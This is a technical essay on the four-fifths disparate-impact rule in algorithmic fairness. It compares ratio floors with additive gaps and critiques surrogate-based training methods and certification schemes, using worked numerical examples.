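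"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" (Feldman et al., 2015) examines whether an outsider who can't inspect a company's algorithm can tell from the data alone that it couldn't fail the 80% rule. The paper's method relies on the fact that a decision can favour one group only if the features behind it carry some information about group membership. If nobody can predict race from the features, no decision based on them can have a disparate impact by race.

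They use the balanced error rate to measure how well a program can predict a person's group from the features. This is the average of the share of the majority that the program takes for minority members and the share of the minority that it takes for majority members. A perfect guesser scores 0 and a coin toss scores 1/2.

Any yes-or-no decision also works as a guess about the group, if one takes everyone accepted for a majority member and everyone rejected for a minority member. Let β be the minority's positive rate and m the majority's. The guess is wrong about a share 1 − m of the majority and a share β of the minority, so

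balanced error = (1 + β − m)/2.

The balanced error is one half minus half the additive gap. With positive rates of 50% and 36%, for example, the gap is 14 points and the balanced error is 43%. Feldman and colleagues' theorem therefore translates the ratio into the additive gap, although they don't present it that way.

The proof is short. If a decision fails the rule, m is at least β/0.8, or 1.25β. The gap is then at least β/4, and the balanced error is at most

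1/2 − β/8.

The converse also holds. Suppose a program guesses each person's group with a balanced error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is now the share of the minority that it classifies as majority. If everyone it classifies as majority is accepted, the minority's acceptance rate is β and the majority's is at least β + β/4, so the ratio is at most 0.8. For any other floor τ, the error threshold is 1/2 − β(1/τ − 1)/2.

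To certify a data set, an auditor trains the best available program to guess the group, estimates β from the data and checks whether the program's balanced error is above the threshold. Feldman and colleagues tried this on three data sets: 118 firefighters' promotion results from the *Ricci* case, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 census income records. They tested the original and 20 versions altered to varying degrees for each data set, using three kinds of classifier. No certified version produced a ratio much below 0.8, and Feldman and colleagues attributed the few just under it to error in estimating β.

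The certificate is weaker than they claim. They say it covers any classifier, but β, the share of the minority that a classifier accepts, differs from one classifier to another. Suppose the minority's positive rate in the data is 40%, which makes the threshold 0.45, and the best guesser's balanced error is 0.46, so the data set passes. A balanced error of 0.46 rules out gaps above 8 points, but a classifier that accepts 4% of the minority and 12% of the majority has a gap of exactly 8 points and a ratio of 0.33. The certificate holds only for classifiers that accept at least 40% of the minority. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the same objection more generally. A classifier can have a disparate impact of any severity while its balanced error is arbitrarily close to 1/2, for example by accepting nobody from the minority and a tiny fraction of the majority.

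Feldman and colleagues recognized that their threshold becomes ineffective as β approaches zero. They warned that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants and hiring few of them. This would evade only their certificate, because it also lowers the minority's selection rate, which would be visible in the ratio of the two groups' rates.

### Repairing the data

If a data set fails, Feldman and colleagues change the features and leave the labels alone. For a numerical feature such as a test score, they find each person's rank within their group, look up the score at that rank in each group, and replace the person's score with the median of those scores. Afterwards the feature has the same distribution in every group, so it gives no information about group membership, and the order of people within each group is unchanged.

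In their made-up illustration, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625.

A full repair can destroy useful information, so Feldman and colleagues also offer partial repairs, which move each score only a fraction of the way. They measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error in predicting the original labels. On the census data, full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, where age was the protected characteristic, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. They suspect that the data sets explain the difference, since other methods lost accuracy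 in the same way. They add that a loss of accuracy may be welcome if the original labels came from discriminatory decisions.

They also repaired the census data for race and sex together, and found that the loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for each alone. But they reported fairness as the average of three ratios, each comparing one group with white men, and an average can hide a group that fails the four-fifths rule. For example, ratios of 1, 1 and 0.5 average 0.83, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold, although one group gets the positive decision half as often as white men.

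Another limitation is that the repair treats each feature separately, but features can reveal a group in combination even when none does so alone. Suppose there are two features, and half of each group scores high on each. In group A the same people score high on both, while in group B everyone who scores high on one scores low on the other. The repair changes nothing, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. A classifier that accepts only people with two high scores would still accept half of group A and nobody from group B.

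The software toolkit AIF360 includes a version of the repair called Disparate Impact Remover. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes it as changing the labels, which is not what Feldman and colleagues proposed. Using the repair on new applicants requires knowing each applicant's group, because the adjustment depends on it. For an employment test, this adjustment comes very close to the score adjustment by race or sex that Congress banned in 1991.

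### What a floor implies about the gap

A ratio floor always limits the additive gap. Write h for the highest positive rate and l for the lowest. If l is at least τh, then

h − l ≤ h − τh = (1 − τ)h ≤ 1 − τ,

where the last step holds because no rate exceeds 1. A floor of 0.8 therefore keeps the gap to 20 points or less. Only rates of 100% and 80% reach that limit. If the best group's rate is 50%, the floor allows a gap of 10 points, and if it is 5%, a gap of one point.

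A cap on the gap between groups' positive rates does not guarantee a minimum ratio between them unless the cap is zero, which requires equal rates. Under any larger cap δ, one group can have a positive rate of δ and another a rate of zero, which makes the ratio 0.

The two measures are linked by

ratio = 1 − gap/h,

so either one gives the other once the best group's rate is known. With a cap of 5 points, the ratio can't fall below 0.9 if the best rate is 50%, or below 0.5 if it is 10%. If the best rate is 5%, the ratio can fall to zero.

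The ratio and the additive gap can disagree in either direction. With rates of 2% and 1%, the gap is one point, which almost any cap would allow, but the ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. With rates of 90% and 75%, the gap is 15 points, which would fail a 10-point cap, but the ratio is 0.83 and passes. An engineer who swaps one constraint for the other as if they were equivalent will therefore get a different classifier with different group thresholds.

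### Which outcome to count

The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. Positive rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The same decisions refuse 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, a ratio of 0.4, which falls far short of it. The additive gap is 15 points either way.

Ruggieri and colleagues found a case of this in the German credit data. Among people with no checking account who wanted to buy a used car, 96.3% had a good credit rating. Among the women in this group who were married, separated or divorced, 84.6% did. The ratio is 0.88, which looks harmless. But 15.4% of these women had bad ratings, compared with 3.7% of the whole group, a ratio of 4.15. There were only 13 such women, two of them with bad ratings, so the difference could easily be chance. Ruggieri and colleagues proposed a stricter test that calculates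 the lift for both outcomes and uses the larger one.

Applying a ratio floor to both outcomes also limits the gap more tightly. If the floor holds for positive rates, the gap g is at most (1 − τ)h. If it holds for refusal rates, which are 1 − h and 1 − l, the gap is at most (1 − τ)(1 − l). Adding the two inequalities gives 2g ≤ (1 − τ)(1 + g), and so

g ≤ (1 − τ)/(1 + τ).

If the ratio constraint applies to both positive and negative rates, τ = 0.8 allows a gap of at most 11 points between two groups' positive rates, reached at 55.6% and 44.4%. A constraint on positive rates alone would allow 20 points. Dwork and colleagues define a similar two-sided ratio as one way to compare how a classifier treats two people. It is the largest ratio between their chances of receiving any given outcome.

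It is easy to apply the four-fifths rule to the wrong outcome by accident. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Its algorithm calculates the share of each group whose set includes the favourable label, then applies the four-fifths rule by dividing one minus the largest share by one minus the smallest. Under the paper's definitions, this compares the shares of people whose sets leave out the favourable label. Shares of 20% and 10% would pass, at 80/90 or 0.89, although one group gets the favourable label half as often as the other.

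James Scanlan, an American lawyer, has long argued that lowering a test's cut-off tends to bring the ratio of two groups' pass rates closer to one while moving the ratio of their failure rates further from it. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. At a cut-off where 80% of the higher-scoring group passes, about 63% of the other group does. If the cut-off is lowered until 95% of the first group passes, about 87% of the second does. The ratio of pass rates rises from 0.79 to 0.92, so the test now satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the lower-scoring group goes from failing 1.85 times as often as the other to failing 2.6 times as often.

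The table adds two stricter cut-offs for the same pair of groups. Each ratio divides the smaller rate by the larger, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Gap in points | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 63% | 17 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
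| 95% | 87% | 8 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Both groups' scores stay the same, but every measure changes with the cut-off. An easier test looks fairer by the ratio of pass rates and less fair by the ratio of failure rates. The gap between the groups' pass rates doesn't settle the matter either, because it is small at very low and very high cut-offs and largest in the middle. Scanlan's pattern is typical of bell-shaped scores, but it doesn't always hold. If only the higher-scoring group had members between two cut-offs, moving from the higher cut-off to the lower one would make both ratios worse.

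The odds ratio, in the last column, is the same whether acceptances or refusals are counted. A group's odds are the number of people accepted for each person refused, so a positive rate of 90% gives odds of 9 and a rate of 75% gives odds of 3. Dividing 3 by 9 gives 0.33. Counting refusals inverts both odds, and the smaller divided by the larger is still 0.33. The odds ratio also varies less than the other two ratios as the cut-off moves, though it isn't constant.

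The odds ratio has drawbacks as a constraint. An odds ratio of 0.33 doesn't mean that one group is accepted a third as often, though people tend to read it that way. A floor of 0.8 on the odds ratio is also much stricter than the four-fifths rule when most people are accepted: if the best group's rate is 90%, every other group needs at least 87.8%, compared with 72% under the four-fifths rule. When positive decisions are rare, the two floors are nearly the same. The odds constraint is also not linear in the classifier's decisions, so it loses a practical advantage of a floor on the ratio of positive rates.

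### When to use each measure

The argument for the ratio is strongest when the benefit is scarce. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, members of the second group have half the chance of getting the job, but the gap is only one percentage point. A 5-point cap on the gap would let the employer hire 5% of one group and nobody from the other. Under a ratio floor, the allowed gap shrinks as the benefit gets scarcer, so the same floor can be used for jobs that are hard to get and those that are easy to get.

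The additive gap is better when the number of people affected matters most. If two groups have positive rates of 90% and 75%, the worse-off group gets 150 fewer positive decisions per 1,000 applicants than it would at the other group's rate. At rates of 2% and 1%, it gets only 10 fewer, yet the first pair of rates satisfies the four-fifths rule and the second violates it. The gap is also the safer choice when most people get the benefit and refusal is the main harm, as with a basic bank account, because the ratio of positive rates can't fall far below 1 unless a large share of a group is refused.

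In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) report that UK law mentions the difference of rates, that the EU's Court of Justice has put more weight on the ratio of refusal rates, and that US law mostly uses the ratio of selection rates. To test how much the choice of measure matters, they ranked rules from the German credit data under each one and compared the top 1,000.

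All the measures agree on which group is worse off, but they disagree on which cases are worst. Ranking the rules by the American ratio would miss a case in which the protected group was refused credit 7.8 times as often as others, and ranking them by the European ratio would miss one in which the protected group got credit only 43% as often. The American ratio and the additive gap picked out mostly the same cases. They agreed because most people in these data have a good credit rating, and when the best group's rate is close to 1, the ratio is close to one minus the gap. This agreement would disappear if few people received the benefit.

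Small numbers make the four-fifths rule unreliable for employers, and they affect classifiers' ratios too. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They then tried to make it fairer by changing how it represents words linked to stereotypes. To compare results by gender, they split 1,000 test cases into those that mention gendered words, such as "she" or "father", and those that don't, and the second group had only 69 cases.

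Averaged over five training runs, the ratio of positive rates between the groups rose from 2.44 to 3.56, which suggests that the attempt had made the model much less fair. The average gap hardly moved, from 14.9 to 15.6 points. The ratio varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.73 after the change. Going from two positive predictions to three in a group of 69 raises the group's rate by only 1.4 points, but that is a 50% increase, so the ratio drops by a third. El Kacemi and colleagues drew no conclusions from the ratio and relied on the gap and on a comparison of error rates. That was sensible with so few cases, but the gap would also change little if a rare outcome really doubled.

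## From 2015: training with a smooth stand-in for the ratio

Feldman and colleagues repaired the data and left the training unchanged. Around 2015, other computer scientists began to put the ratio floor, or a substitute for it, into the training itself. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its decisions) would alter the loss, a measure of the model's errors. It then shifts the parameters to lower the loss, and repeats. This method can't use the ratio of positive rates directly, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no decisions and so leaves the ratio the same.

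Suppose a model scores each person and accepts those who score above zero. In a group of 1,000 people, a tiny change in one parameter usually moves nobody across zero, so the positive rate stays the same. When one person does cross, the rate jumps by 0.1 percentage points. The rate is therefore a step function of the parameter, with zero slope between jumps.

The floor is also non-convex in the parameters, although it is linear in the decisions. If a constraint is convex, averaging the parameters of any two models that meet it gives another model that meets it. If the loss is convex too, any local optimum is also a global one. Suppose 10% of group A score 95 on a test, 80% score 60 and 10% score 20, while in group B 10% score 95, 10% score 60 and 80% score 20. A cut-off of 80 accepts 10% of each group, and a cut-off of 10 accepts everyone, so both have a min-ratio of 1. Their average, 45,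 accepts 90% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 0.22.

### The covariance proxy

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, a paper that grew out of a 2015 workshop version, gave both problems as reasons not to train on the p%-rule directly. They constrained a covariance instead. Let z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and let d be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive if the model accepts the person and negative if it doesn't. The covariance is

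(1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ,

where N is the number of people and z̄ is the average of z, which is the first group's share of them. For a linear model, d is a weighted sum of the person's features, so the covariance is linear in the weights and has a slope everywhere. Multiplying out the sum gives

z̄(1 − z̄) · (average d in the first group − average d in the second).

A limit on the covariance therefore caps the difference between two average distances. The method enforces a proxy, because this limit involves neither the positive rates nor their ratio.

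The training problem is to minimise the loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where the developer chooses c. This problem is convex for logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs). Lowering c usually raises the ratio and reduces accuracy. The developer has to find the right value by trial, because Zafar and colleagues could establish the link between the covariance and the ratio only by experiment. The scale of c also has no fixed meaning, because doubling every weight in the model doubles every distance, and so the covariance, without changing any decision.

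Training uses group membership only in the constraint, so the finished classifier does not need it as an input. For an attribute with several values, such as race, the developer adds one covariance limit for each value.

With the business-necessity defence in mind, Zafar and colleagues also proposed a reverse program, which minimises the size of the covariance while keeping the loss within (1 + a) times that of the unconstrained classifier, for a chosen allowance a. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, in which case a = 0 returns the original classifier, although they describe a = 0 as giving the greatest fairness possible without losing accuracy. A stricter version limits each person's loss, so that a developer can guarantee that particular people who would have succeeded without the constraint still do.

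### Zero covariance, poor ratio

Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In group A, 50 people are at a signed distance of +1 from the boundary and 50 are at −1. In group B, 20 people are at +4 and 80 are at −1, so the few far above the boundary offset the many just below it. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets the strictest possible limit on it. Yet it accepts 50% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 0.4.

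In the journal version of *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that zero covariance doesn't imply equal rates. They also state that equal rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough sample, but this isn't true in general. If 50 people in group B were at +4 and 50 at −1, both groups would have a positive rate of 50%, but B's average distance would be 1.5 and the covariance 0.375. A limit of c = 0 would rule out this classifier, even though its min-ratio is 1.

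The gap between the covariance and the ratio also appeared in their own experiments. On artificial data, they trained an SVM with a curved boundary and a covariance limit of zero. In the journal version, the SVM accepted 45% of one group and 37% of the other, a ratio of 0.82. The 2017 paper reports a ratio of 0.97 for an SVM trained the same way on data generated by the same procedure.

### What the covariance limit cost in accuracy

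The clearest figures come from artificial data with 4,000 people, about half with positive labels. Zafar and colleagues varied how strongly group membership correlated with the label and trained logistic regression under progressively tighter limits.

| Link between group and label | Covariance limit | Accuracy | Min-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 87% | 0.45 |
| Weaker | Loose | 82% | 0.70 |
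| Weaker | Tight | 74% | 0.98 |
| Stronger | None | 87% | 0.24 |
| Stronger | Loose | 71% | 0.62 |
| Stronger | Tight | 60% | 0.99 |

A coin toss would get about 50% here, so with the stronger link the tight limit removed most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Zafar and colleagues also tried the person-by-person version, which rules out levelling down by keeping everyone in the better-off group whom the unconstrained classifier had accepted. With the weaker link, it reached a ratio of 0.93, but accuracy fell sharply to 64%.

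They then used two real data sets, averaging over five random splits into training and test data. One has 45,222 census records, labeled positive if the person's income is above $50,000. The other has 41,188 bank clients, labeled positive if they signed up for a term deposit. According to the journal version, logistic regression without a constraint was 84.6% accurate on the census data and accepted 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.31. On the bank data it was 91.1% accurate and accepted 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the others, a ratio of 0.24.

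Zafar and colleagues report that on both data sets a covariance of zero went with a ratio of about 1 in training, often with a small loss of accuracy. But accuracy had little room to fall, because about 75% of the people in the census data and 89% of the bank's clients have negative labels, and a classifier that rejects everybody is right about all of them. On the bank data, rejecting everybody loses only 2.4 points of accuracy. The constrained classifiers moved in that direction, closing the gap by rejecting young and old clients whom the original had accepted, which does not help a bank looking for customers. On the census data they accepted more women and fewer men.

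The journal version measures unfairness by the additive gap instead of the ratio. It compares the covariance method with separate thresholds for each group, chosen after training. For a fair comparison, the covariance-limited model also used gender as an input. The separate thresholds did slightly better on the census data. They reached 84.0% accuracy with a gap of 7 points, or 82.8% with a gap of 1 point, while the covariance-limited model reached 83.9% with a gap of 9 points.

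### Ramp-loss rate constraints

*Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) constrains the ratio itself during training. It requires group A's positive rate to satisfy r_A ≥ κ·r_B, with κ = 0.8 for the four-fifths rule. On its own, this constraint would let A's rate exceed B's by any amount, but a developer can add the reverse constraint, r_B ≥ κ·r_A.

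To make the rates continuous, they use the ramp function, max(0, min(1, ½ + d)). It is 0 for anyone more than half a unit below the boundary, 1 for anyone more than half a unit above it, and rises linearly in between. If a randomised classifier accepts each person with probability equal to the ramp's value, the average of the ramp over a group is exactly the group's expected positive rate. The constraint then applies exactly to the ratio of expected rates in the training data.

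The ramp still isn't convex, so Goh and colleagues solve a series of convex problems:

1. Rewrite the constraint as κ·r_B + (1 − r_A) ≤ 1, so that it limits a sum of an acceptance rate and a refusal rate.
2. Replace each person's ramp value by a convex function that is never lower than the ramp and equals it at the current model. For an acceptance rate, this is the hinge, max(0, ½ + d), if the person is currently at ½ or below, and the constant 1 if the person is higher.
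3. Solve the resulting convex problem, which amounts to training an SVM repeatedly with different weights on different people.
4. Go back to the second step with the new model.

Because the substitutes never understate the left-hand side, every model in the series satisfies the original constraint, and the objective never gets worse from one model to the next. But the procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best, and which solution it reaches depends on the starting model. In the fairness experiment, the starting model had all its weights at zero, so it accepted everyone with probability one half, which meets any floor.

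Goh and colleagues compared their method with the 2015 version of the covariance method on 48,842 census records, with men and women as the groups. The κ they set predicted the ratio on new data well. Their classifier was much more accurate at any given ratio, and it reached ratios that the covariance method didn't reach at any value of c. That limit is hard to reconcile with the later finding that zero covariance went with a ratio near 1 on census data. The reason may be that Goh and colleagues' features included gender, which Zafar and colleagues normally left out. When Zafar and colleagues included it in their 2019 comparison, their method also had trouble removing the gap.

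Goh and colleagues also found that ordinary yes-or-no classifiers seemed to work better in practice than randomised ones, even though the ramp matches the rate exactly only for randomised classifiers. A developer who trains a randomised classifier and then deploys it with a fixed cut-off has to measure the ratio again.

The choice of surrogate matters a lot. The table compares several on the two groups of 100 from the zero-covariance example. The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which logistic regression uses to turn scores into probabilities.

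| What the training averages | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Distance, as in the covariance | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Hinge | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Ramp | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Sigmoid of 10 × distance | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Under the hinge, group B appears to be ahead because each of its 20 accepted members counts as 4.5 people. The sigmoid can't exceed 1, but it gives every rejected person at −1 a value of 0.27, which lets the example pass a floor of 0.8 even though the true ratio is 0.4. The ramp is exact only because nobody in the example is within half a unit of the boundary.

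### True rates for the weights, a surrogate for the model

One way to train under a constraint is to add its violation to the loss, multiplied by a weight. If the weight is too low, the model still violates the constraint, and if it is too high, the model loses more accuracy than necessary. A training program can adjust the weight as it runs, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when the model meets the constraint by a margin.

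Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model update needs the constraint's slope, and so a surrogate. The weight update needs only the size of the violation, which the program can find by counting decisions. Their method therefore uses surrogate rates to update the model and true rates to update the weights. In the example above, a program that used the sigmoid for both would compute a ratio of 0.82 and stop raising the weight. With true rates, it would keep raising the weight, because group B's rate is 20%, half of the 40% it needs.

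Cotter and colleagues describe training as a game between two players, one choosing the model to lower the total and the other choosing the weights. With a convex loss and convex constraints, such a game settles on a solution. With a neural network, it may cycle forever among models that each lean too far to one side. Their solution is to keep the models from many rounds and pick one at random to decide each new person's case. To reduce the collection, they record every saved model's loss and violations, then find the best mixture by linear programming, a standard method for problems in which everything is linear. The best mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. For a ratio floor in its pairwise form, that is at most 3 models with two groups and 31 with six.

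The mixture approximately meets the true constraints, on average over the random choice, and its loss is about as low as that of the best model that meets the surrogate constraints. The proof requires a surrogate that never understates a violation, which excludes the plain sigmoid. It also assumes a program that finds a nearly optimal model for any given weights. Nobody has such a program for neural networks, and Cotter and colleagues used gradient descent.

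Their worked example is a version of the 80% rule that requires at least 80% of all positive decisions to go to the minority. This differs from the four-fifths rule, and they trace it to a 1995 US housing law. If 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and all 200 succeed, then at most 50 of the other 800 can, a positive rate of 6.25%.

The method works for any constraint that is linear in the groups' rates, such as a ratio floor or a cap on a gap. In a longer paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) tested it with a cap on gaps in positive rates. They divided the bank's clients into five age groups and compared each group's positive rate with the overall rate, allowing two points of slack. These are the results for a linear model on 9,042 test clients.

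| Training method | Test error | Worst group, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.4% | 1.5 points over |
| Hinge for model and weights, last model | 11.4% | 2.0 points inside |
| Hinge for model and weights, small mixture | 9.5% | 0.3 points inside |
| True rates for weights, small mixture | 9.5% | 0.2 points over |
| True rates for weights, best single model | 9.3% | 0.4 points inside |

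The last model trained with the hinge predicted the more common class for every client, so it met the limit but found no customers. The other three constrained models' error counts differ by fewer than 20 clients, so this test doesn't show that using true rates is better than using a hinge. The single model met the limit on the test data, but the mixture, which is the version with the theoretical guarantee, slightly missed it.

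A classifier that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new people. In another experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a small neural network on 4,320 criminal defendants and constrained how often it gave a positive prediction to people in each group whose true label was positive. The mixture exceeded the limit by less than 0.1 points on the training data, by 1.1 points on the 1,225 test defendants and by 8.5 points on a validation set of 612.

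Cotter and colleagues also warn that, in their experience, multiplicative slack is less likely than additive slack to give reasonable models, because training can loosen a ratio limit by moving every group's rate. For example, if no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, raising the overall rate loosens the limit. A ratio floor on positive rates has the same weakness because, as Scanlan pointed out, lowering a shared cut-off tends to raise the ratio. A training program that can't use group membership may therefore meet a floor just by accepting more people from every group, which is harmless for some decisions but costly for a lender.

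### Bounded surrogates in 2025

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, returned to a single surrogate for everything, but one that stays close to the true step. One option is the sigmoid, and the other is Goh and colleagues' ramp with its corners rounded by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)) for a small number μ. Both lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying the distance by a number such as 10 brings them closer to a step.

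They apply the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint on the surrogate rates, requiring each group's surrogate rate to be at least four-fifths of the other's. They solve this with a constrained-optimisation algorithm, so there is no penalty weight to tune. In their experiments, a penalty strong enough to reduce unfairness further could cut accuracy severely, while a hard constraint could have a much milder effect.

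Their guarantee concerns the additive gap, however, and its limit is slightly too low. If everyone's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' surrogate rates differ by at most ε, then the true rates differ by at most (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), not ε + γ as they say. The two limits are nearly the same when γ is small. For example, let γ be 0.2. In group A, the model accepts 25% of people, each with a surrogate value of 0.8, and everyone else has a value of 0. In group B, it accepts nobody, and everyone has a value of 0.2. Both surrogate rates are 0.2, so ε is 0, but the true gap is 25 points, above their limit of 20.

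In that example the surrogate ratio is 1 and the true ratio is 0, so a bound on the gap is not enough for a ratio floor. One can work out a bound for the ratio under the same condition. A group with true rate r has a surrogate rate of at least (1 − γ)r and at most γ + (1 − γ)r. If the surrogate rates meet a floor of τ, and the best group's true rate is h, it follows that

true min-ratio ≥ τ − γ/((1 − γ)h).

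With γ = 0.01 and a floor of 0.8, the true ratio is guaranteed to be at least 0.78 if the best group's rate is 50%, but the guarantee drops to 0.60 if that rate is 5%. At a rate of 1%, there is no guarantee. As with sampling error, the problem is worst when positive decisions are rare.

The condition on γ is also strict, because a single person on the boundary has a surrogate value of 0.5 and breaks it. Making the surrogate steeper leaves fewer people with intermediate values, but it brings back some of the flatness that the surrogate was meant to remove. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.2, and multiplying the distance by ten inside the sigmoid makes the slope there over 400 times smaller. Khatti and colleagues report that steeper surrogates gave better results and didn't make training harder with their algorithm.

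### Rate constraints with privacy

Training data on race, health or income may need differential privacy, a guarantee that removing any one person's record would barely change the probability of producing a given model. The standard method caps each person's contribution to every gradient step and adds random noise to the total. This works for an ordinary loss because the loss is a sum with one term per person. A ratio constraint is harder to split up this way because its effect on one person's score depends on the decisions about everyone else in the group.

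Separating the model from the constraint weights helps here. At each step, the program can count the members and acceptances in every group, add noise to the counts, and use the resulting rates to set the weights. Once the weights and group sizes are fixed, the rest of the update is again a sum over people, so the program can cap each person's contribution and add noise to the sum as usual. Such a method can enforce a ratio or a gap, but only as accurately as the noisy counts allow.

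The noise doesn't shrink as the group gets smaller. If it typically shifts a count by five people, the measured rate is off by half a percentage point for a group with 500 acceptances among 1,000 members, but by 10 points for a group with 20 acceptances among 50. A low rate makes the ratio unreliable even in a large group. With 20 acceptances among 1,000 members, the half-point error is a quarter of the group's rate, so the measured ratio can easily move from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1 while the additive gap hardly changes.

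## From 2017: the most accurate classifier under a ratio floor

A classifier trained with a surrogate can lose accuracy because of the floor itself and because the surrogate only approximates the floor. Separating the two losses requires knowing the highest accuracy possible under the floor. From 2017, computer scientists worked this out for an idealised decision-maker who knows every applicant's true probability of a positive label. If the decision-maker is also allowed to use group membership, the most accurate classifier accepts the members of each group whose probability is above that group's threshold.

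### The floor as a linear program

Write η for a person's probability of a positive label and f for the probability with which a randomised classifier accepts them. Rejecting the person is a mistake with probability η, and accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − η. Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η: it saves 0.4 errors if η is 0.7 and adds 0.4 if η is 0.3. Averaged over everyone, as Celis and colleagues write it,

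error = π + average of (1 − 2η)·f,

where π is the share of people with a positive label, which is also the error rate of a classifier that rejects everybody. The error is linear in f, and so is every group's positive rate. The most accurate classifier under a floor of τ is therefore the solution of a linear program:

minimise the average of (1 − 2η)·f, subject to r_i − τ·r_j ≥ 0 for every ordered pair of groups and 0 ≤ f ≤ 1 for every person.

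This problem is easier than training because its unknowns are the decisions themselves, not a model's parameters.

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, solved the two-group problem with Lagrange multipliers, and the method works for any number of groups. Each constraint gets a price, μ_ij, which is the extra error that a slightly tighter constraint would cost. The price is zero for any pair of groups that meets the floor with room to spare. Accepting a member of group i then has three effects:

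- It changes the expected errors by 1 − 2η.
- It raises r_i, which helps in every pair where i has to keep up with another group. This is worth Σ_j μ_ij.
- It also makes i a harder group for the others to keep up with, which costs τ·Σ_j μ_ji.

One person moves the rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so the last two effects count 1/p_i times as much, where p_i is the group's share of the population. The classifier should accept the person if the total is an improvement, which happens when η is above

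t_i = 1/2 − (Σ_j μ_ij − τ·Σ_j μ_ji) / (2p_i).

Everyone in group i faces the same threshold because the formula has no term that varies within the group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, give a shorter argument for the same conclusion under the p%-rule. For any given set of group positive rates, accuracy is highest when each group's positive predictions go to the members most likely to be positive. The multipliers then determine the rates.

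If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold starts somewhere other than 1/2. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should start from 0.8, because it expects to lose money on any loan with a lower probability of repayment. The floor then shifts each group's threshold up or down from 0.8, as it does from 1/2.

### The three-group example, solved

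Groups A, B and C, with 1,000 applicants each, had positive rates of 50%, 42% and 36%. Those rates don't determine how many people are close to the threshold, so we assume the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A, between 0 and 0.862 in B, and between 0 and 0.781 in C. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone then gives the original rates.

Only the ratio of C's positive rate to A's falls below a floor of 0.8, so only one multiplier, μ, is above zero. Each group is a third of the population, so C's threshold is 0.5 − 1.5μ and A's is 0.5 + 1.2μ. Raising μ brings the rates closer together until C's is 0.8 times A's, at μ ≈ 0.014. The table shows this result and those for stricter floors and a 10-point cap on the additive gap.

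| Constraint | Thresholds (A, B, C) | Positive rates (A, B, C) | Min-ratio | Extra error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 42.0%, 36.0% | 0.72 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.8 | 0.517, 0.500, 0.479 | 48.3%, 42.0%, 38.7% | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Floor of 0.9 | 0.539, 0.500, 0.457 | 46.1%, 42.0%, 41.5% | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Floor of 0.95 | 0.553, 0.496, 0.449 | 44.7%, 42.5%, 42.5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
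| Floor of 1 | 0.568, 0.489, 0.443 | 43.2% for all | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Cap of 10 points | 0.518, 0.500, 0.482 | 48.2%, 42.0%, 38.2% | 0.793 | 0.02 |

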